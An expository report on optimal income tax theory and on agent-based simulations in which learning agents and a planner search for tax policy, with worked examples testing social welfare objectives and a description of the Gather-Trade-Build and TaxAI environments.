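# Designing tax and economic policy with simulated economies of learning agents, and choosing the social objective

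## The tax design problem and why researchers simulate it

Optimal taxation is the branch of economics that studies which taxes would serve a society best, given some view of what "best" means and given that people change their behavior when taxes change. Since about 2020, a number of computer scientists and economists have used simulations to study this question. They build a small artificial economy of agents, which are simulated people or households who work and learn how to respond to taxes. They also train a planner, a simulated government that searches for the tax policy that scores highest on a chosen measure of social welfare.

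The planner optimizes whatever measure its designers give it. Scoring tax schedules by total income will probably produce a different tax system from scoring them by how well off the poorest are, and neither result can be used to decide which measure is better. A study therefore needs both a believable economy and a defensible objective, and a mistake in either can make its conclusions wrong. Most of the ideas involved come from income tax theory and are older than the simulations.

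### Brackets, marginal rates and rebates

Most income taxes divide income into brackets, and each bracket's rate applies only to the income inside it. Suppose the rate is 10% on the first 20,000 and 30% on everything above. Someone who earns 50,000 pays 2,000 on the first 20,000 and 9,000 on the remaining 30,000, for a total of 11,000, or 22% of their income. But they would pay 30% on the next unit they earn. The rate on the next unit of income is called the marginal tax rate, and it is the rate that matters when a person decides whether to work another hour.

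In many simulations, the government returns the revenue in equal shares, as a rebate. For example, three people who earn 20,000, 50,000 and 80,000 under the schedule above pay 2,000, 11,000 and 20,000 in tax. The government collects 33,000 and gives each of them 11,000 back, so they finish with 29,000, 50,000 and 71,000. Money moves from the highest earner to the lowest, even though all three face the same schedule and get the same rebate. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), the study that did most to start the current line of work, uses this arrangement. Its planner sets the marginal rates for a fixed set of brackets, and its agents share the revenue equally.

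My three taxpayers behaved very conveniently, of course.

 They went on earning exactly what they had earned before the tax, and real people don't.

### Mirrlees's problem

If a government could tax ability instead of income, it could redistribute without discouraging anyone from working, because people can't lower their tax bill by reducing their ability. But the government can observe only income, which depends on both ability and effort. A person who can earn 50 an hour and a person who can earn 20 an hour will both report 20,000 if the first works 400 hours and the second works 1,000. If the government taxes incomes of 20,000 lightly to help people with low earning power, it also gives the higher-wage person a reason to work less and get the same low tax.

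The Oxford economist James Mirrlees set out the modern form of the problem in *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation* (1971). He noted that a government might guess at a person's earning power from their degrees, address or age, but that income is the natural evidence and probably the most reliable. However, taxing income weakens the incentive to work. If a tax equalised everyone completely, nobody would have a reason to do unpleasant work, so the government has to leave some inequality and decide how much.

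In his model, each person has a skill level n and works for a fraction y of their time, which supplies n·y units of labour. Their utility, or how well off they consider themselves, rises with what they consume and falls with the time they work. The government knows how skill varies across the population but can't base each person's tax on their skill. It announces a single rule c(z), the amount that anyone who supplies labour z may consume after tax. People then choose the hours that suit them best under that rule. The government wants the rule that leads to the highest total welfare, among those under which the economy can produce everything people consume. This is hard because the government can't evaluate a rule until it has worked out how everybody would respond to it.

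Mirrlees acknowledged several simplifications in his model. Its economy is timeless, so nobody saves. Everyone has the same tastes, nobody can emigrate, running the tax costs nothing, and people choose their work by rational calculation. He thought the last assumption might be seriously unrealistic for high earners, who sometimes seem to work for reasons barely connected with pay. He also said he would rather not have ruled out migration.

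### The Saez formula

Mirrlees's theory had less influence on practical tax debates than one might expect. Saez (2000), in *Using Elasticities to Derive Optimal Income Tax Rates*, gave some reasons. The theory yielded few general results, the schedules that economists computed from it swung widely with the utility function they picked, and its most useful conjectures about high earners depended on the distribution of skill, which nobody can observe. Saez's remedy was to rewrite the theory in quantities that economists can estimate. In its simpler version, which leaves out any tendency to work more just because one has become poorer, the best marginal rate at income z is:

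T'(z) = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a·e)

Here T(z) is the total tax on an income of z, and T'(z) is the marginal rate at that income. The elasticity e is the percentage by which income rises when the share people keep after tax rises by one per cent. The term a describes the shape of the income distribution around z. It equals z times the density of taxpayers at z, divided by the share of taxpayers who earn more. A high value means that a lot of income is earned where the rate would discourage work, relative to the number of higher earners who would simply pay more tax.

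G represents the value judgement. It is the average welfare weight on everyone who earns more than z, where a welfare weight is how much a gain to one person counts in the objective, measured here against a unit of government revenue. An extra dollar for these earners counts as much as a dollar of revenue if G = 1, and not at all if G = 0.

Diamond and Saez (2011), in *Derivations of Optimal Tax Formulas*, derive the formula step by step from a small thought experiment. Suppose the government raises the marginal rate by a small amount Δτ, only on income between z and z + Δz. Everyone above that band pays Δτ·Δz more. If H is the share of people who earn less than z, revenue per head of population rises by Δτ·Δz·(1 − H). The people who pay it lose the same amount, and each dollar of their loss has a weight of G in the objective. They have no reason to work less, since their own marginal rate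 hasn't changed.

People inside the band do have a reason. With h for the density of taxpayers, there are h·Δz of them, and each cuts their income by Δτ·e·z/(1 − T'). The government loses T' on every dollar they no longer earn. If the schedule was already the best available, the gain and the loss must cancel:

(1 − G)(1 − H) = h·z·e·T' / (1 − T')

Divide both sides by 1 − H, write a for z·h/(1 − H), solve for T', and the formula drops out.

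*The Case for a Progressive Tax* (Diamond and Saez, 2011) applies the formula to American data. At an income of $100,000, roughly where the top tenth of earners began, a was 2.05. With e = 0.25, a middling estimate, and an assumed G of 0.5, a·e is about 0.51 and the rate is 0.5/1.01, or 49%. For the top one per cent, a was about 1.5. If the objective gives almost no weight to extra consumption by people that rich, G is close to zero and the rate is 1/(1 + 0.375), or 73%. The actual top rate at the time, with federal, state and sales taxes combined, was about 42.5%.

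These figures are sensitive to their inputs. The optimal top rate falls to 54% with an elasticity of 0.57, measured on income after deductions, and rises to 80% with an elasticity of 0.17, measured on income before deductions. Both estimates come from the same empirical study. The welfare weight matters just as much. With e held at 0.25, raising the weight on top earners from zero to 0.72 makes the existing 42.5% rate optimal. Better data could narrow the range for e but not for G, which somebody has to choose.

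### What the formula takes for granted

Applying the formula this way treats the economy as a single period, but people earn and pay tax every year and can move income between years. For example, Americans realised a surge of capital gains in 1986, just before the tax on them went up. In the long run, taxes might also affect whether people train for demanding careers, though Diamond and Saez concede that there is little compelling evidence either way.

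The user also needs to know the elasticity under the new tax, which nobody has yet observed. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that the "optimal" rate keeps changing because both e and a shift once the rates change. This is a fair criticism of plugging in last year's estimates, but less so of the formula itself, which describes a condition that holds at the best schedule, with e and a measured there. The difficulty is finding that schedule using estimates made under current taxes.

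Finally, the derivation assumes that a tax change affects only the people whose own rates it changes. That can't be quite right in an economy with trade. If a builder puts up fewer houses because of a higher tax rate, the woodcutter sells less timber, perhaps at a lower price, and earns less even though the woodcutter's own rate hasn't changed. Zheng and colleagues regard this independence assumption as the main weakness of the Saez approach in economies like theirs.

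Theorists have tried to relax these assumptions mathematically, but the algebra quickly becomes unmanageable. According to Zheng and colleagues, the multi-period theory gives concrete results only for economies of two steps. Researchers use simulation because a computer can run an economy with many periods, trade and very different people even when nobody can solve it. However, Diamond and Saez argue that a theoretical result should guide policy only if it rests on a mechanism that matters in practice, survives changes in the modelling assumptions, and leads to a tax that people could accept and officials could run. These conditions are much harder to check for a simulation with hundreds of settings than for a formula with three inputs.

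### Agents that learn, and a planner that moves first

An agent-based model is a simulation in which economic outcomes arise from the interacting decisions of many agents. The programmer specifies what each agent can do, lets them all act, and measures results such as total output or the price of wood, instead of writing equations for them. In traditional agent-based models, the programmer also writes the agents' behaviour as fixed rules, such as "work fewer hours if the tax rate passes 40%".

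Reinforcement learning replaces such rules with training by trial and error. An agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. A simulated worker's reward is usually its own utility, which rises with after-tax income and falls with labour. The planner's reward is the social welfare function, which turns everyone's outcomes into one number that the planner tries to maximise. It might be a plain sum of utilities, or it might favour the poor.

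Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings and can end up at a poor solution without any sign that something went wrong. Older methods tend to do better on problems they can solve. Rawat tested several methods on a textbook model of one household that divides its output between consumption and saving. Dynamic programming, which computes the best choice for every possible situation, scored 45.86 in about 14 seconds. One reinforcement learning method came close, with 45.82 in 33 seconds, and another took nearly ten minutes to reach 45.17. The reason to use learning agents is therefore that some economies are too complicated for dynamic programming.

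Adding a planner above the agents makes the simulation a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits first and followers respond. The planner announces a tax schedule and the agents adjust their work to it, so the planner should take that adjustment into account when choosing the schedule. At an equilibrium, no agent could do better under the announced schedule, and no other schedule would give higher social welfare once the agents had responded to it. Mirrlees used calculus to study the same problem. Researchers who simulate it look for the equilibrium by two-level learning, in which the agents adapt to the planner's policy while the planner adapts to the agents.

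### The Lucas critique

Researchers simulate agents that learn, even though economists have decades of data on how people respond to taxes, largely because of an argument the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. People choose their behaviour in light of the policies in force at the time, so the patterns in historical data reflect those policies. If a government changes a policy because of such a pattern, the pattern may change too.

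Income elasticities are a good example. Many American executives exercised their stock options in 1992, ahead of a rise in the top tax rate in 1993. An economist who mistook that jump in income for a lasting response to tax rates would have badly overestimated how much high earners reduce their income when rates rise, because the executives had mostly changed when they received it. Similarly, the gap between the estimates of 0.57 and 0.17 depends on which deductions the law allows, so a reform that removed those deductions would make the higher estimate out of date.

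The Lucas critique applies especially to agents with fixed rules. If a programmer fits the rules to behaviour under the old tax, the agents will keep following them under a new one, even if the rules no longer make sense. Agents trained by reinforcement learning can learn a new response to each tax schedule, including responses the programmer didn't anticipate. Zheng and colleagues write that their framework doesn't suffer from the Lucas critique. That seems too strong, because the agents relearn only their behaviour, and their goals and options stay as the designers set them.

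### From fixed rules to fitted models

Early agent-based work on tax used fixed rules and mostly concerned compliance. A 2011 model simulated how small businesses decide whether to report their income honestly. In 2013, researchers used another model to search for audit programmes that would raise more revenue, with Chile and Italy as cases. They calibrated its agents' behaviour to match experimental results. Neither model had a planner that learned a tax schedule while the taxpayers learned how to respond to it.

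A team based at Salesforce Research, a software company's research arm, released a first version of The AI Economist in 2020 and published the full study in 2022. Its main simulated economy is a grid on which four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses. The team tuned it to roughly match the 2018 US income distribution, but they called it a test bed and said its conclusions were not meant for the real world.

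Later projects enlarged the population and tied more of the economy to data. TaxAI, a simulator that followed the AI Economist, included larger numbers of varied households. Rawat describes a 2025 model by Mi and colleagues that runs in a calibrated TaxAI economy with 1,000 households, compared with 100 in an earlier study. In the same year, Karten and colleagues used a language model instead of purpose-built neural networks to simulate both the workers and the planner. Each worker gets a short written biography and a skill level drawn from a distribution they fitted to 2023 US census survey data.

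By 2026 researchers were also adding institutions. The economy in *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) has a firm and a bank as well as households, and its government anticipates how households will change their spending and work when it sets taxes. Such models are still only partly fitted to data. Karten and colleagues took their workers' earning power from the census survey, but the language model determines how those workers respond to a tax, and that response is what Mirrlees and Saez were most concerned with.

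## Writing down the social objective and testing it

The choice of objective can reverse the ranking of two taxes before anyone trains a planner. Zheng and colleagues scored several standard taxes on two measures of social welfare. The Saez tax always beat a simplified version of the US federal schedule on a weighted sum of utilities, but often lost to it on equality times productivity, especially in economies with ten agents. The results differ because the two formulas reward different things, so someone who saw only one score would think the ranking more settled than it is.

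Fortunately, objectives are much easier to test than economies. Two invented people and a calculator are enough to expose most of the trouble.

### A two-person economy

Suppose one person can earn 1 coin per unit of labour and another can earn 3. Each person's utility is their consumption minus l²/2, the effort of working l units, so each extra unit is more tiring than the last. The government taxes all income at a flat rate τ and splits the revenue equally between them.

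Each person works until the coins they keep from one more unit of labour just cover the extra effort, which happens at l = (1 − τ) × wage. With no tax, the two people work 1 and 3 units and earn 1 and 9 coins. A tax multiplies both incomes by (1 − τ)^e, where e is the elasticity. With this effort cost, e equals 1, which keeps the algebra short but is high compared with the 0.25 that Diamond and Saez treated as a mid-range estimate. The best tax rates here will therefore probably be lower than in a realistic economy.

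Each person's rebate is 5τ(1 − τ), which leads to:

- Poorer person's consumption: (1 − τ)(1 + 4τ)
- Richer person's consumption: (1 − τ)(9 − 4τ)
- Poorer person's utility: (1 − τ)(0.5 + 4.5τ)
- Richer person's utility: (1 − τ)(4.5 + 0.5τ)

The calculations for this economy and the other small examples below are original to this report. They apply published formulas to invented numbers.

### From total output to the worst off

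The simplest objective is total output, z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N, where zᵢ is person i's income before tax. Officials can measure it, and nobody has to compare one person's well-being with another's. Here it equals 10(1 − τ), so any tax lowers it. It doesn't depend on who gets the output or how hard they worked for it.

A utilitarian instead adds up utilities, u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N. Stantcheva (2022), in *Social Preferences*, treats this as the special case of a weighted sum in which every weight is 1. Its appeal is that it counts everyone equally and takes effort into account. In the two-person economy the sum is 5(1 − τ²), which is again highest with no tax. A coin is worth the same to both people in this economy, so moving coins between them doesn't change the sum, and the tax discourages work. The usual utilitarian argument for redistribution doesn't apply here because it assumes that an extra coin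 matters less to someone who already has many.

The Nash product multiplies everyone's utilities together: u₁ × u₂ × … × u_N. It comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, in which the parties pick the deal that maximises the product of their gains. A 10% rise in one person's utility counts as much as a 10% rise in anyone else's, so a small absolute gain to someone badly off can outweigh a larger one to someone comfortable. The tax rate that maximises the Nash product is 26.9%.

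The worst-off rule, usually associated with the philosopher John Rawls, scores a policy by the lowest utility alone, min(u₁, …, u_N). It suits someone who thinks nobody deserves their earning power and that inequality is acceptable only if it helps those at the bottom. Under this rule, the best rate is 4/9, or 44.4%. The obvious objection is that the tiniest gain to the person at the bottom would justify any loss to everyone else.

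The power mean turns these into settings of a single dial:

M_p = ((u₁^p + … + u_N^p) / N)^(1/p)

The power mean of people's utilities is the ordinary average at p = 1. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks policies the same way as the Nash product. As p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest utility. A small gain to person i counts in proportion to u_i^(p − 1), where u_i is that person's utility. So if one person has half the utility of another, a gain to them counts the same at p = 1, twice as much at p = 0 and four times as much at p = −1. A researcher can choose p or try to infer it from past decisions.

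| Objective | Best tax rate | Total output | Poorer person's utility | Richer person's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, or sum of utilities (p = 1) | 0% | 10.00 | 0.50 | 4.50 |
| Nash product (p → 0) | 26.9% | 7.31 | 1.25 | 3.39 |
| Power mean, p = −1 | 34.9% | 6.51 | 1.35 | 3.04 |
| Poorer person's consumption | 37.5% | 6.25 | 1.37 | 2.93 |
| Poorer person's utility (p → −∞) | 44.4% | 5.56 | 1.39 | 2.62 |

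The first increases in redistribution give the poorer person most of the benefit they can get from it. Going from 26.9% to 44.4% raises their utility by only 0.14 and lowers the richer person's by more than five times as much. The choice of p determines whether that is worth doing.

The power mean has a technical weakness. It needs positive utilities when p is zero or below, and its result depends on where zero utility is set. Adding 1 to both people's utility changes nothing real, but it lowers the best rate under the Nash product from 26.9% to 22.3%. The sum and the worst-off rule don't have this problem. In the main economy of the AI Economist, an agent with no coins has a utility of about −1.3 before doing any work, so a designer would have to choose a new zero before using the Nash product there.

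### Consumption or utility

The poorer person's consumption and utility peak at different tax rates, and the gap is worth understanding because several published objectives count only money. For any elasticity, the poorer person consumes (1 − τ)^e × (1 + 4τ). A slightly higher tax changes this in proportion to

4(1 − τ) − e(1 + 4τ)

The first term is the gain from redistribution and the second is the loss as incomes shrink. Consumption peaks where they cancel:

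τ = (4 − e) / (4 + 4e)

The best rate is 37.5% with an elasticity of e = 1 and 75% with e = 0.25. If e is 4 or more, even the poorer person would consume most with no tax. The one-step economy in Zheng and colleagues' work uses an effort cost that rises with the 3.5th power of labour, which implies e = 0.4 and would put the best rate here at 64%.

The poorer person's utility peaks at a higher tax rate because they also work less as the tax rises. As the rate goes from 37.5% to 44.4%, they lose about 0.02 coins of consumption but save effort worth about 0.04. An objective based only on coins leaves out the saved effort.

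### Equality times productivity

The best-known objective from the AI Economist multiplies two numbers. Productivity is the total number of coins that the agents hold. Equality is

1 − (N / (N − 1)) × Gini

where the Gini index is the sum of |C_i − C_j| over all ordered pairs of agents, divided by 2N times the total. C is each agent's holding after taxes and rebates. The factor N/(N − 1) stretches the scale so that equality is exactly 0 when one agent owns everything. People can understand both halves without any training in welfare economics, and the planner can't do well by neglecting either. Perfect equality in poverty scores badly, and so does a rich economy whose wealth sits in one pair of hands.

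It looks like a balance between two goals, but the multiplication can be undone. The score equals total coins minus the sum of the gaps between every pair of agents, divided by N − 1. Now line the agents up from poorest to richest. The holding at position k enters those gaps with a plus sign for each of the k − 1 agents below it and a minus sign for each of the N − k above it. Collecting terms, the score is a weighted sum of holdings in which position k has the weight

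2(N − k) / (N − 1)

With four agents, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0, so the richest agent's coins add nothing to the score. Incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 100 give a score of 66.7. Raising the top income to 200 leaves the score unchanged, because the drop in equality from 0.42 to 0.26 exactly cancels the rise in total income from 160 to 260.

The economist Amartya Sen proposed a similar measure in the 1970s, average income times (1 − Gini), which also weights incomes by rank. Sen's version lacks the stretching factor, so with four people the weights on total income would be 7/4, 5/4, 3/4 and 1/4 from poorest to richest, and the richest person still counts a little. The two versions are nearly the same in a large population but can differ a lot in a small one. With two people, equality times productivity is twice the poorer person's consumption, so the best tax is 37.5%,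 whereas under Sen's version it is zero.

This makes the objective depend on how many agents the researcher simulates. Suppose we clone both people, so that two earn 1 and two earn 9. Wages, choices and rebates stay the same, but the best tax under equality times productivity falls from 37.5% to 6.25%. When Zheng and colleagues compare runs with four and ten agents, the value judgement therefore changes along with the economy, which might account for some of the differences they see.

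Plenty of people would agree with Diamond and Saez, who gave extra consumption by the top one per cent almost no weight. But this objective gives the richest person zero weight because of rank alone, however small the gaps. Among four people earning 50, 51, 52 and 53, the one earning 53 gets no weight. The score would also rise if the government took 100 coins from the richest person and lost 99 of them on the way to the poorest. I doubt that many people who find "equality times productivity" appealing have that in mind.

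The objective also leaves out effort. If every agent had to work twice as long for the same coins, their utilities would fall but the planner's score wouldn't change. These issues extend beyond the original study because later simulators use the same two goals. In *EconoJax* (2024), a much faster simulator that can train an economy of 100 agents in about 13 minutes, the government again maximises equality while preserving productivity.

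### Weighting utility by inverse income

Zheng and colleagues call their other objective utilitarian. It is a weighted sum of utilities in which each agent's weight is inversely proportional to the agent's coins, and the weights are scaled to add up to 1. An agent with a tenth of another's coins therefore gets ten times the weight. This is not the usual meaning of "utilitarian", and the label in their data deposit, "inverse-income weighted utility", is more accurate.

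The weights strongly affect how tax policies rank. In the one-step economy, as in the two-person economy, an agent's utility rises linearly with after-tax income, so an equally weighted sum would be highest with no tax. Yet Zheng and colleagues report that the free market scored substantially worse there than the Saez tax, which must be due to unequal weights.

Giving the poor more weight seems reasonable, but if the weights are recalculated whenever holdings change, the score can fall even when one agent gains and nobody loses. Suppose two agents hold 1 and 9 coins and, ignoring effort, each has utility 2(√C − 1), where C is the agent's coins. This function is from the family that the AI Economist uses. The agents' utilities are 0 and 4, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 0.40. If the richer agent's holding grows to 16 coins, that agent's utility rises to 6, but their weight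 drops to 1/17 and the score falls to 0.35.

The score falls because it is an average, and the richer agent's gain moved weight towards the agent with the lowest utility. The size of the drop depends on the curvature. With the exponent of 0.23 that Zheng and colleagues list in their preprint, the same change lowers the score only from 0.575 to 0.570. But almost everyone would want an objective never to fall when someone gains and nobody loses. Economists call this the Pareto principle. Equality times productivity satisfies it, but only weakly, because a gain to the richest agent leaves the score unchanged.

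The recommended tax alone reveals none of this. In the two-person economy, the inverse-income objective is highest at a tax rate of 37.5%, the same rate that maximises the poorer person's consumption. The rates match only because the incomes happen to be 1 and 9, so a sensible-looking answer in one economy is weak evidence that the formula is sound.

### Dividing utility by income

Karten and colleagues also weight each worker's utility by inverse income, but they use income before tax and don't scale the weights to add up to 1. Their planner maximises the sum of u_i/z_i.

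In the two-person economy, the formula gives a score of 1 + 4.56τ, which rises with every increase in the tax. The score is highest just short of a 100% tax, when both people have almost stopped working and consume almost nothing. This happens because the tax reduces z as well as u. When someone earns less, their weight rises, and the higher weight raises the score even though the person is worse off.

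Even with curved utility, the score can still rise when everyone becomes poorer. With utility 2(√C − 1) and no taxes, two people earning 16 and 100 have a combined score of 0.56. If their incomes fall to 9 and 64, the score rises to 0.66.

The tax rates that Karten and colleagues report are far below 100%. Their utility function penalises very low consumption, their planner can move each rate by at most 20 percentage points at a time, and language-model workers may not cut their hours as sharply as the formula assumes. So the flaw may have had little effect on their results, but a more capable planner would be more likely to find it.

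The benchmark is also derived from a different objective than the planner's sum of u/z. In an appendix, Karten and colleagues derive the Saez tax from the average of G_i(u_i), where G_i converts a person's utility into social value. That derivation has no term for how a person's weight changes with their income, so the resulting schedule needn't be the best one under the sum of u/z. Part of any gap between it and the planner could therefore come from the difference in objectives. The mismatch is less worrying in their seven-bracket experiment, where they tried a grid of schedules and kept whichever scored highest on the planner's objective.

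### Taking the logarithm of output

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game*, give each government the objective log(Y) × (1 − Gini), where Y is total output and the Gini index covers both income and wealth. They use the logarithm to shrink the numbers and keep training numerically stable.

When the objective is the logarithm of Y multiplied by (1 − Gini), the unit of Y affects how much weight equality gets relative to output. Measuring Y in cents instead of dollars adds about 4.6 to the logarithm, and because that constant is multiplied by (1 − Gini), equality counts for more. With the plain product Y × (1 − Gini), the same change makes the result 100 times larger for every policy, so the ranking stays the same.

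In the two-person economy, log output times (1 − Gini) is highest at a tax of 19.1% if output is measured in coins, and at 63.7% if it is measured in hundredths of a coin.

Output in Guo and colleagues' simulations is around 5 million. Suppose one policy yields output of 5 million with a Gini index of 0.30, and another yields 5.5 million with 0.31. If output is measured in single units of money, the more equal policy scores higher, at 10.80 against 10.71. If it is measured in millions, that policy scores lower, at 1.13 against 1.18. In tens of millions, output is below 1 and its logarithm is negative, so the score rises as inequality gets worse.

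At the scale that Guo and colleagues report, equality dominates the score. Doubling output from 5 million would raise the score by 4.5%, about as much as lowering the Gini index from 0.30 to 0.27. Someone might sincerely value equality this highly, but numerical stability would be an odd reason to do so. Taking the logarithm of the whole product, Y × (1 − Gini), would have kept the numbers small without this side effect, since a change of unit would only add a constant to every score.

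### Applying weights to gains

Giving more weight to the poor doesn't have to cause such problems. In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, Saez and Stantcheva (2013) apply weights to small gains and losses around an existing policy, not to anyone's level of utility. To judge a small budget-balanced reform, they multiply each person's gain or loss in money by that person's welfare weight, g_i, and add up the results. The reform is desirable if the total is positive, and a tax system is locally optimal if no such reform is desirable. The government does not maximise an overall objective.

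In the two-person economy, suppose the government introduces a 1% tax. The poorer person pays about 0.01 coins, the richer person pays about 0.09, and each gets about 0.05 back, so the poorer person gains about 0.04 and the richer person loses about 0.04. Any change in how much they work hardly affects their utility, because each had already chosen the hours that suited them best. With equal weights the gain and loss cancel, which is why the sum of utilities peaks at zero tax. With weights of 1 and 1/9, the inverse of their incomes, the weighted sum rises by about 0.036, so the government should introduce the tax.

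For a flat tax, Saez and Stantcheva derive the best rate as

τ = (1 − ḡ) / (1 − ḡ + e)

where ḡ is the average weight when each person counts in proportion to their income, divided by the ordinary average weight. If only the poorer person matters, ḡ is 0.2 and the best rate is 0.8/1.8, or 44.4%, the same as under the worst-off rule. With weights inversely proportional to income before tax, ḡ is 0.36 and the best rate is 39.0%. Those are the weights that sent the sum of u/z towards a tax of 100%. Used on gains, they lead to a moderate tax.

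The method also handles the case of the agents who had 1 and 9 coins. The richer agent's seven extra coins have a positive weight and nobody loses any, so the change must count as an improvement. John Q (2023), in *Utilitarianism comes to benefit-cost analysis*, quotes similar draft guidance from the US Office of Management and Budget, which would have analysts calculate a regulation's net benefits for each income group and then weight them by how the group's median income compares with the national median.

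Saez and Stantcheva's weights can reflect ideas of fairness that a sum of utilities leaves out. In Stantcheva's example, the weights depend on whether people earned their income or were lucky. They might also depend on whether someone grew up in a disadvantaged family, or would have worked if there had been no benefits to claim. A simulated planner could use such weights only if the designers had built family background and luck into the simulation.

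However, the method is local. It evaluates small changes around one policy, and if several tax systems each pass the test, it can't rank them, as Saez and Stantcheva acknowledge. This makes it hard to use in reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every policy the planner tries. The AI Economist uses a different method, although its planner's reward at each step also comes from a change in social welfare. That change is the difference between two weighted levels of welfare, each with its own weights.

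One workable compromise is to calculate the weights at a starting policy, freeze them, have the planner maximise the weighted sum of utilities, then recalculate the weights at the policy it found and repeat. In the two-person economy, with weights inversely proportional to consumption, the successive best rates are 39.0%, 28.1%, 31.5% and 30.5%, and they settle at 30.7%, where recalculating the weights no longer changes the best rate. The procedure isn't guaranteed to converge in a complicated simulation, but each round at least trains the planner on an objective that can't fall when someone gains and nobody loses.

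### Reading the appendix and the code

The objective described in a study's main text may differ from the one its planner maximised. The main text of the AI Economist bases the welfare weights on inverse pre-tax income, but the methods section bases them on coin holdings after taxes and rebates. Suppose two agents earn 1 and 9 coins, and the government moves 2 coins from the richer to the poorer. If an agent's utility from holding C coins is 2(√C − 1), the outcome scores 1.65 with weights based on pre-tax income and 2.01 with weights based on holdings.

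The preprint also has every agent start with zero coins, where 1/C is undefined. The software must handle that case, perhaps by adding a small constant or setting a minimum, and the choice matters. If one agent has 0.01 coins and three others have 10 each, the poorest agent has 99.7% of the total weight, which makes the "utilitarian" objective nearly the same as the worst-off rule. Anyone who wants to reuse the objective can look up the reward function in Salesforce's public code repository, *Foundation + AI Economist*, which has been read-only since November 2023.

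The discount factor is another hidden setting in the social objective. The planner in the AI Economist discounts rewards by a factor of 0.998 per step, so an improvement at the end of a 1,000-step run counts about 14% as much as the same improvement at the start. Karten and colleagues don't discount rewards.

Some climate-economics models that maximise global welfare use Negishi weights, which hold the current distribution of income between world regions fixed. Without these weights, the models would recommend evening out incomes between regions. An abstract reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2016) calls the weighting a key ethical assumption that is "virtually unknown to most model users".

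### A checklist

All of these tests take minutes, and the time to run them is before training starts:

- Give one person more consumption and change nothing else. If the score falls, discard the objective.
- Cut everyone's consumption by a tenth and leave their hours alone. The score should fall.
- Keep consumption fixed and double everyone's hours. If the score doesn't move, the objective ignores effort, and the study should admit it.
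- Restate all money in cents. The ranking of policies should stay the same.
- Add a constant to everyone's utility. If the best policy changes, somebody has to defend the choice of zero.
- Replace each person with two identical copies. If the best policy changes, don't compare results across population sizes.
- Set one person's income to zero and make another's utility negative, then check what the code returns.
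- Take 100 coins from the richest person and find the smallest number that must reach the poorest for the score to rise. People who would never read a welfare function can still say whether that number is acceptable.
- Work out which objective each benchmark tax maximises. If it differs from the planner's, some of the planner's advantage may come from the scoring.

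## Building the simulated economy and its people

Once designers have chosen an objective, the planner's advice depends mainly on how the simulated people respond to a tax. Some designers give their agents a reward and let them learn. Others describe a person to a language model and ask what that person would do. A third approach is to fit the agents to data on real households' behavior. The economy also needs rules about what people can make, buy and save, and those rules limit which taxes designers can study.

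### Gather-Trade-Build

Gather-Trade-Build, the main economy in Zheng and colleagues' AI Economist, is a grid of 25 by 25 cells for four agents or 40 by 40 for ten. Wood and stone appear at random on certain cells, and agents collect them by walking there. Water, houses and other agents block their way. An agent can use one unit of wood and one of stone to build a house, for which it receives between 10 and 30 coins. The payment equals the agent's building skill, which stays fixed during a run.

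These differences in skill are enough to create occupations. Suppose wood and stone each sell for 6 coins. An agent with a skill of 10 gets 12 coins by selling one of each, but 10 by building with them. An agent with a skill of 30 can buy both for 12 coins and earn 30 by building, for a profit of 18. In the trained economy, the less skilled agents became gatherers and the most skilled became builders, although nobody had programmed those roles.

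Agents trade through a continuous auction. They can offer to buy or sell one unit at any whole price from 0 to 10 coins, and an offer expires after 50 steps if nobody takes it. When two offers match, the trade uses the older offer's price, so if one agent is asking 3 coins for a stone and another then bids 8, the buyer pays 3. Moving, gathering, trading and building all require labour, at the same rates for every agent.

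A run has ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven brackets, in increments of five percentage points. At the end of the year, each agent pays tax on its income. Income is the change in an agent's coins since the year began, so buying materials reduces it and unsold wood isn't taxed. An agent can gather materials in one year and build with them in the next, which gives it some control over when it earns.

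Each agent sees an 11-by-11 window around itself, about a fifth of the smaller map. It also knows its own skills and holdings, the market's recent prices and open offers, the tax rates, and last year's incomes with the names removed. The planner sees everyone's holdings, the market, and who earned what last year. It doesn't see skills, so it faces Mirrlees's problem. It doesn't see the map either, but showing it the map made no difference in pilot runs.

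But Mirrlees's problem is easier with four people than with a whole country. In the four-agent version, only the most skilled agent earns enough to reach the bracket from 204 to 510 coins. The planner can't tax skill directly, but it knows which agent will pay the rate it sets for that bracket.

This economy has no consumer goods, no employers, and no interest on savings. Agents' utility depends on the coins they hold, so they never spend coins on things they enjoy. Nobody buys the houses, so the simulation creates the coins an agent receives for building one, and the tenth house pays as much as the first.

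The agents' behaviour comes entirely from the reward, and the comparison with real people is loose. Besides the rough fit to American incomes, Zheng and colleagues point to specialisation as a realistic pattern. One of their figures allows a more precise comparison. A standard regression on the four agents' incomes and taxes gives an elasticity of about 0.87, compared with Diamond and Saez's 0.25 for real taxpayers. If both numbers are right, these agents respond to taxes more than three times as strongly as people do, and a planner trained on them will probably recommend lower tax rates than it should.

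### Households that save

To study taxes on wealth or investment income, researchers need an economy in which people save. Economists often use a model that goes back to Truman Bewley and Rao Aiyagari. Its households can't buy insurance against a drop in earnings, so they save in good years and draw on their savings in bad ones.

Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TaxAI*, turned this model into a training environment for up to 10,000 households. Each household decides how long to work and how much to save. Its income is

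i = W·e·h + r·a

where W is the wage, e is the household's productivity, h is its hours, r is the interest rate and a is its savings, which can't fall below zero. Each year's productivity depends partly on last year's and partly on chance. Households also have a fixed probability of becoming "superstars", with a productivity several times the average. They get utility from consuming, so saving has a cost that it doesn't have in Gather-Trade-Build.

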